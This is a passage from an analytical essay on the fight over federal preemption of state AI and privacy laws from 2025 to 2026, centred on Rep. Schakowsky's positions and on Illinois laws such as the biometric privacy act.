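The data on compliance costs were poor. Supporters repeatedly cited more than 1,000 AI bills introduced in state legislatures that year, but most bills never become law, and many of these dealt with narrow subjects. When Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, asked for data on the cost of a patchwork of state laws, Heather offered an estimate of 330,000 euros for complying with one part of the European Union's AI law and said he knew of no good figures for Colorado because companies did not yet have to comply. Thierer cited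 a newspaper report that European businesses spend 40 percent of their technology budgets complying with regulations. That figure covers far more than AI, and Kak objected that the state laws had little in common with Europe's.

The most useful ally for the moratorium's supporters was Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, who was not at the hearing. In 2024 he had signed the country's first broad state AI law, which requires disclosures and impact assessments for systems used in important decisions. He warned at the time that it created a "complex compliance regime", and by May 2025 he was backing the moratorium. Thierer said that Colorado officials had tried to repair the law but could not agree on basic terms such as "developer" and "consequential decision". Privacy Daily's *House Republican AI Moratorium Doesn't Block Consumer Protection Claims* (2025) reports that he also said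 Colorado legislators were trying to roll the law back.

Polis's change of position makes it hard to dismiss the moratorium as a favor to Republican donors. It is good evidence that a broad state law can be difficult to carry out, but much weaker evidence against a simple notice rule like the one in Illinois, which the moratorium would have blocked along with Colorado's law. In her statements that month, Schakowsky did not answer the complaint about compliance costs, though it deserved an answer. A legislature can exempt small firms from the heaviest duties, as her own 2022 bill did by requiring impact assessments only from large data holders.

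### From a party-line vote to 99 to 1

Schakowsky's side lost every vote in the House. At the committee's markup on May 13 and 14, Pallone offered an amendment to remove the moratorium and lost 24 to 29 (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *Full Committee Markup*, 2025). The 24 votes in favor match the number of Democrats on the committee, so Schakowsky almost certainly voted for it. The committee then approved the communications part of the bill, which contained the moratorium, 29 to 24.

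The full House passed the bill 215 to 214 on May 22. Every Democrat who voted, including Schakowsky, opposed it, as did two Republicans, Thomas Massie of Kentucky and Warren Davidson of Ohio, according to 5 Calls' *Stop State AI Regulation Ban in the "One Big Beautiful Bill" Act* (2025). The bill also cut taxes and Medicaid, so the vote is weak evidence of what members thought of AI. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the bill, said in June that she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted no. Because the bill passed by one vote, her opposition would have defeated it.

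Republicans had put the moratorium in this bill because the Senate can pass budget reconciliation bills by simple majority. Most other bills need 60 votes to end debate, and Republicans held 53 seats. The Byrd rule limits reconciliation to budget measures by allowing any senator to object to a provision that is extraneous to the budget. A provision is extraneous if it does not change federal spending or revenue, or if the change is merely incidental to its policy aims. The Senate's parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on whether the objection is valid. If it is, the provision comes out unless 60 senators vote to keep it.

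The ban on enforcing state laws was an obvious target because it would move almost no federal money. The House had paired it with $500 million for the Commerce Department to modernize its computer systems with AI. Obernolte said it made no sense to spend the money while state laws interfered with the project. The connection was weak, because the department could have bought its software with state laws still in force, such as the Illinois requirement that employers notify job applicants.

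On June 5 the Senate Commerce Committee released a version with a firmer link to the budget. It would have withheld federal broadband subsidies from states that chose to regulate AI, according to the *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The law firm Jenner & Block calls this approach "more subtle, but similarly-intentioned" in *What's Next for State AI Regulation* (2025). A state could have kept its AI laws by giving up the money, but that would have been a hard choice for a state with many rural homes still waiting for a connection. The parliamentarian decided on June 21 that the provision could stay, according to Tech Policy Press' *(AI Moratorium) Artificial Intelligence and Information Technology Modernization Initiative* (2025).

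The moratorium passed its procedural test but failed for lack of political support. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, worried about its effect on her state's law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. She and Ted Cruz agreed on a five-year version with exceptions for such laws and for children's online safety, but she withdrew her support a day later and offered an amendment to strike the moratorium. The Senate adopted her amendment 99 to 1 early on July 1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting no.

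The lopsided count exaggerates how many senators opposed the idea, since Cruz himself voted to strike the moratorium once the compromise had collapsed. There is also no evidence that Schakowsky changed any senator's vote. She had argued publicly against the moratorium seven weeks earlier, but so had many others, including 40 state attorneys general from both parties. The decisive break came from a Republican who wanted to protect a Tennessee law. Trump signed the bill without the moratorium on July 4, leaving Illinois free to enforce its hiring law when it took effect the following January.

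## Floor or ceiling: the preemption disputes since July 2025

After the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium, supporters of a single national standard tried again through a defense bill, an executive order, a set of children's safety bills and a new privacy bill. Unlike the moratorium, several of these proposals included federal rules. Opponents could no longer object only that Congress was removing protections without replacing them, and also had to explain what was wrong with the federal rules.

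### The defense bill and the executive order

In November 2025, supporters of a moratorium tried to add one to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill that Congress almost always passes. A draft executive order against state AI laws leaked the same month. Schakowsky and about 80 other House Democrats signed a letter opposing both. They argued that Congress should not freeze state safeguards, "least of all when there are no meaningful federal protections in place", and offered to work on a federal law (Matsui, 2025).

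Schakowsky signed a second letter, which the Office of Rep. Yvette Clarke (2025) released on December 3. Its signers called state laws consumers' only recourse "unless and until Congress acts in a comprehensive manner". Colleagues led both letters, so the letters are better evidence of what she would endorse than of how she would argue the case herself.

By December 3, the attempt to put the measure in the defense bill had failed. Some Republicans had opposed including it there. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, told reporters on December 2 that its backers were "looking at other places" for it (Belanger, 2025, *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*).

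President Trump signed the executive order on December 11. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *Executive Order to challenge or deter state laws*, the order directs the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and the Commerce Department to publish an evaluation of those laws. States with laws the administration objects to could lose some federal broadband money. The order also directs the Federal Communications Commission to consider a disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

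A president can instruct federal agencies but cannot repeal a state law. VanDruff and Gorecki (2025) point out in *New Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* that the order "does not itself preempt state laws". The Justice Department would have to persuade a court that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal law. Six months after the order, the White House had given no sign of suing a state or withholding money, according to AP's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead*. State legislators had introduced more AI bills than in the previous year.

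Schakowsky appears to have made no public statement on the signed order. In March 2026, Don Beyer of Virginia and 33 colleagues introduced a bill to repeal it, the *Guaranteeing and Upholding Americans' Right to Decide Responsible AI Laws and Standards Act* (2026). Schakowsky was not among the original cosponsors, who included three other Illinois Democrats, though members can add their names later. Her absence means little, since she had already signed a letter opposing the draft order.

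### The children's online safety bills

On December 2, 2025, Schakowsky's subcommittee held a hearing on 19 bills to protect children and teenagers online. In her written statement, she called on Congress to pass a comprehensive privacy law. "Until then," she wrote, "blocking states from protecting kids is a shameless handout to corporations and billionaires." The phrase "until then" leaves room for overriding state laws once a federal privacy law exists.

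She did not state that condition aloud. In the hearing transcript (Hendrix, 2025, *House Hearing on Legislative Solutions to Protect Children and Teens Online*), she talked mostly about three women she had met the day before, whose children had died. Her remark about states is hard to follow, but she seemed to be objecting that they could not pass their own bills. She gave the rest of her time to Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, who spoke about the FTC.

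Schakowsky was clearer at the markup on December 11, the day Trump signed his order. She called the legislation "terribly inadequate" and said "we do have to allow states to participate". She was also "furious" with large technology companies, according to *US House Subcommittee Advances 18 Child Online Safety Bills* (Hendrix, 2025). The legal argument came from Frank Pallone, who objected that the bills would put a ceiling on children's privacy and safety. The subcommittee advanced all 18 bills, with party-line votes on the two best known, the Kids Online Safety Act and an update of the children's privacy law.

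Supporters' legal argument for a national standard was stronger than their appeal to convenience. Gus Bilirakis, who sponsored the Kids Online Safety Act, said at the hearing that courts had struck down well-meant state laws for violating the First Amendment. He had narrowed his bill to design features so that it would survive a challenge. That is a good argument for careful drafting, but a carefully drafted federal law could still let states go further at their own legal risk.

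At the full committee's markup of nine bills on March 5, 2026, Schakowsky called the legislation "still weak" and urged her colleagues to vote no. Her prepared statement mentioned neither state laws nor preemption. She said she was waiting for "the real bill", which suggests she objected to the quality of the federal rules as well as the loss of state ones.

### The SECURE Data Act and Illinois's biometric law

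John Joyce, a Pennsylvania Republican, introduced the SECURE Data Act in April 2026 after leading a Republican working group on privacy for 15 months. When the subcommittee took up the bill on June 3, Schakowsky first objected to the process, saying the parties had worked together on privacy until then but "Democrats have really not been included". She used her question time to ask Caitriona Fitzgerald of EPIC how the bill would benefit corporations instead of the American people and what would protect consumers better. In the transcript from Hendrix (2026), *House Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Hosts Hearing*, she mentions neither preemption nor Illinois in her opening remarks or questions.

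Both would have strengthened her case. The 2022 bill she sponsored overrode state laws "covered by" its provisions but listed sixteen kinds of state law that would survive. It also preserved remedies under state common law, which courts develop through their decisions (U.S. Congress, 2022). The SECURE Data Act overrides state law in one sentence, which bars states from keeping or enforcing any law that "relates to the provisions of this Act", and the section lists no exceptions (U.S. Congress). "Relates to" is much wider than "covered by", and Fitzgerald told the subcommittee that the Supreme Court had called such language "deliberately expansive".

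Illinois's biometric law shows the difference. Suppose a gym in Schakowsky's district scans its members' fingerprints at the door. The Illinois law requires their written consent and lets a member sue if the gym doesn't get it. Members would have kept those rights under the 2022 bill. The SECURE Data Act also regulates biometric data, so the Illinois law almost certainly "relates to" it and would be preempted. The gym would probably still need consent under the bill's own rules for sensitive data, but members could no longer sue. Only the FTC or a state attorney general could enforce those rules, and the gym would first get a chance to fix the violation.

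A photo app that builds faceprints from uploaded pictures would face even fewer requirements, because the bill's definition of biometric data appears to exclude data generated from photographs and recordings. A faceprint would still be personal data, so the bill might preempt the Illinois rule for the app as well. Neither law would then require the app to get its users' consent.

An employee who clocks in with a fingerprint might keep the state's protection, because the bill does not treat people acting in an employment context as consumers. But the bill also has rules about decisions to deny someone "an employment opportunity", and a court would have to decide whether Illinois's requirement that employers tell applicants about AI relates to those rules. A list like the one in 2022 could have avoided these uncertainties.

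LaCasse's *US SECURE Data Act faces criticism during first hearing in Congress* also includes the Illinois law among those the bill could override. The Reason Foundation's *The SECURE Data Act could reduce compliance costs and improve consistency* is friendlier to the bill, but it too describes the bill as a federal ceiling.

The sponsors point first to the states that have no general privacy law. Bilirakis said it was unacceptable that people's protection depended on where they lived. Twenty-two states had passed such laws by June. Kate Goodloe of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, said 21 of them shared the same core structure, which the bill adopts. The bill would let people see, correct and delete their data, and opt out of its sale. Ashli Watts of the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce said her state's very similar law had passed unanimously and that a Democratic governor had signed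 it.

Fitzgerald replied that technology companies had written the original model for those laws and that privacy groups had opposed it. She said the bill's data minimization rule let companies collect any data they disclosed in a privacy policy. The bill also does not require impact assessments, which were the main duty on AI systems in 2022. In her written testimony, Fitzgerald (2026) concluded that weak rules combined with broad preemption are worse than no federal law.

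Jay Obernolte challenged that conclusion, saying that the weakest state standard is no standard and that more than half the states had none. Fitzgerald answered that most businesses already offer the same basic rights to customers in all 50 states. She gave no figures, and a company can withdraw what it offers voluntarily, so people in states without a law would probably gain something from the bill. People in Illinois would lose the power to enforce their biometric law themselves, and the trade-off looks even worse for Californians. The 2022 bill would have given more to people in states without a law and taken less from people in Illinois and California. According to Goodloe, only one state's general privacy law was in force when the committee approved that bill, so preemption would have displaced much less state law then.

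### A three-year pause on laws about AI development

The day after the hearing, Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" and require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) adds that the leading AI companies would face audits twice a year.

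This was a much narrower pause than the 2025 moratorium. It would have blocked state safety rules for the largest developers, but probably not Illinois's hiring rule, which governs how employers use AI. In return, the draft would have imposed federal duties, which Democrats had demanded in 2025, but House Democrats rejected it within hours. The Consumer Federation of America objected in its *CFA Statement on the "Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026"* that the draft would let AI companies do as they pleased while in many cases stopping states from protecting their residents. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

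Schakowsky appears to have made no public statement on the draft, which would have tested her position better than the moratorium did. Trahan, who had signed the November letter with her, was willing six months later to trade some state power for federal rules.

### The cost to small firms

Supporters of preemption still had little data on what differing state laws cost small companies. Watts told the June hearing that nearly two-thirds of small businesses in a US Chamber of Commerce report worried about the cost of complying with them, up 14 percentage points in a year, but that figure doesn't measure what they spent. She also cited a cost of up to $1 trillion for fragmented privacy laws, matching ITIF's estimate, and said $200 billion of it would fall on small businesses. When Obernolte asked Goodloe how hard it was for small firms to deal with 22 state laws, she said the landscape was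 complicated but gave no figure.

Goodloe's evidence supports both sides. If 21 laws share one structure, a company that complies with the first has done much of the work for the others. But states had made at least 30 amendments to their laws, and companies have to keep track of them. A large company can assign that to its lawyers, while the owner of a small online shop may have to do it personally.

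The argument is much weaker for the new state laws on advanced AI, because they apply to large developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). They will have 72 hours to report incidents. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require annual independent audits from 2028, which no other state requires, as Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

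These three laws are a patchwork, but a company can comply with all of them by following the strictest rule on each point. A developer that reports every serious incident within 72 hours will meet California's deadline too. New York's law places no obligations on a two-person startup. Anthropic endorsed California's law, and Meta called it "a positive step".

Other state AI laws vary too much to judge as a group. States passed more than 100 of them in 2025, and BusinessGhana's *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown* cites a study finding that 69 percent put no requirements on AI developers. Many deal with deepfakes or the government's own use of AI. A small employer in Illinois does have to comply with the hiring law, but sending a notice costs far less than writing an impact assessment.

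Opponents of preemption also cite a weak statistic. To argue that regulation and innovation can coexist, the California Attorney General (2025) noted that the state was home to 32 of the top 50 AI companies. Most of those companies probably chose California for its engineers and investors, long before it passed SB 53.

### The reach of general laws

The claim that existing laws already cover harms from AI was better supported in some areas than in others. Fitzgerald told the June hearing that Meta, Snap, YouTube and TikTok had agreed in May 2026 to pay a Kentucky school district $27 million over addictive designs that had harmed students. The district did not need a law on recommendation algorithms to reach this agreement.

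But the SECURE Data Act might have put such cases at risk. Fitzgerald warned that many of the Kentucky claims concerned matters the bill also regulates, so companies could have argued that the bill overrode those claims. Anyone who thinks general laws are enough should want a preemption clause that clearly leaves them in force, like the one in the 2022 bill.

General laws also miss practices that are harmful but not deceptive. Fitzgerald gave the example of a grocery store that uses loyalty program data to work out the most each customer will pay for eggs. If the store discloses this in its privacy policy, it has deceived no one, so a law against deception would be of little help. A state that wanted to stop the practice would probably need a specific rule.

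The largest recoveries also came under specific laws. Tyler Bridegan, who used to run privacy enforcement for the Texas attorney general, said Texas had more than once recovered over a billion dollars from a company under consent-based laws. He supported the SECURE Data Act, yet he named Illinois's biometric law among those that had led to some of the largest settlements in U.S. history. Texas's success also weakens Fitzgerald's claim that a privacy law is essentially unenforceable if individuals cannot sue, since a well-staffed attorney general can do a great deal to enforce one.

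Amba Kak objected in 2025 that lawsuits cannot undo some harms. That objection is strongest for catastrophic risks such as an attack on a power grid. The laws in California, New York and Illinois require companies to plan and report in advance, and consumer-protection law imposes no comparable duty.

### What a federal replacement would have to offer

Schakowsky has mostly said that federal protections must come before, or together with, any limit on the states. That fits her 2022 bill, which would have replaced state laws on the day it took effect. It only partly answers the charge that she supports preemption only when her party writes the bill, because the children's bills and the SECURE Data Act also offered federal rules. She opposed those as too weak, but she has never said how strong federal rules would have to be to replace state laws.

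Pallone told the June hearing that a federal law must exceed the strongest protections of any state. Obernolte preferred something in the middle that took the best of what each state offered. Pallone's standard is hard to meet, since one state may have the best rules on data brokers and another the best on biometrics. California's officials did not think that even the 2022 bill met it. Schakowsky accepted that bill anyway, so she has been more flexible in practice than Pallone's standard would allow, and closer to judging a bill by whether it would leave most people better off.

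By December 2026, the main AI bills in Congress instead left stronger state laws in place. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Because the bills set a floor, nobody has to prove that the federal rules are better than every state's.

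That matters most for Trahan's bill, which sets no binding federal safety standards. If it also overrode state laws, Illinois would lose its audits and get nothing equivalent. Schiff's bill would require approval before a company released an advanced model, a stricter rule than any of the three states has. Overriding state laws with a standard that strict would be easier to defend, though the states would still lose the power to respond if the regulator approved models too readily. The drawback of all three bills is that companies would have to follow both federal and state rules.

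### Whether a pause would make Congress act

No pause took effect, so nobody knows for certain what one would have done. But California's record gives some support to Obernolte's warning that states grow attached to their own laws. The board of the state's privacy agency voted in 2022 to oppose any federal law that would override residents' rights, and in June 2026 the agency joined 18 state attorneys general in opposing the SECURE Data Act.

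Yet state laws have also given Congress a model. Watts said that Kentucky's businesses had waited several years for a federal privacy law before turning to their own legislature. Joyce then based his bill on laws that Kentucky and other states had passed.

Members of Congress who wanted a national law wrote more serious proposals after the moratorium failed than while it was pending. The 2025 moratorium would have imposed no duties on AI companies. A year later Obernolte himself was proposing audits, and by December there were three bills that would let the government block a dangerous model. State laws are only one possible reason for the change, since AI systems also became far more capable over those months. Still, the sequence makes it hard to believe that Congress needed a pause on state laws before it would negotiate.

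State laws have not been enough to make Congress enact any of the three bills either. All three will expire when this Congress ends in early January 2027, within days of the New York and Illinois laws taking effect.
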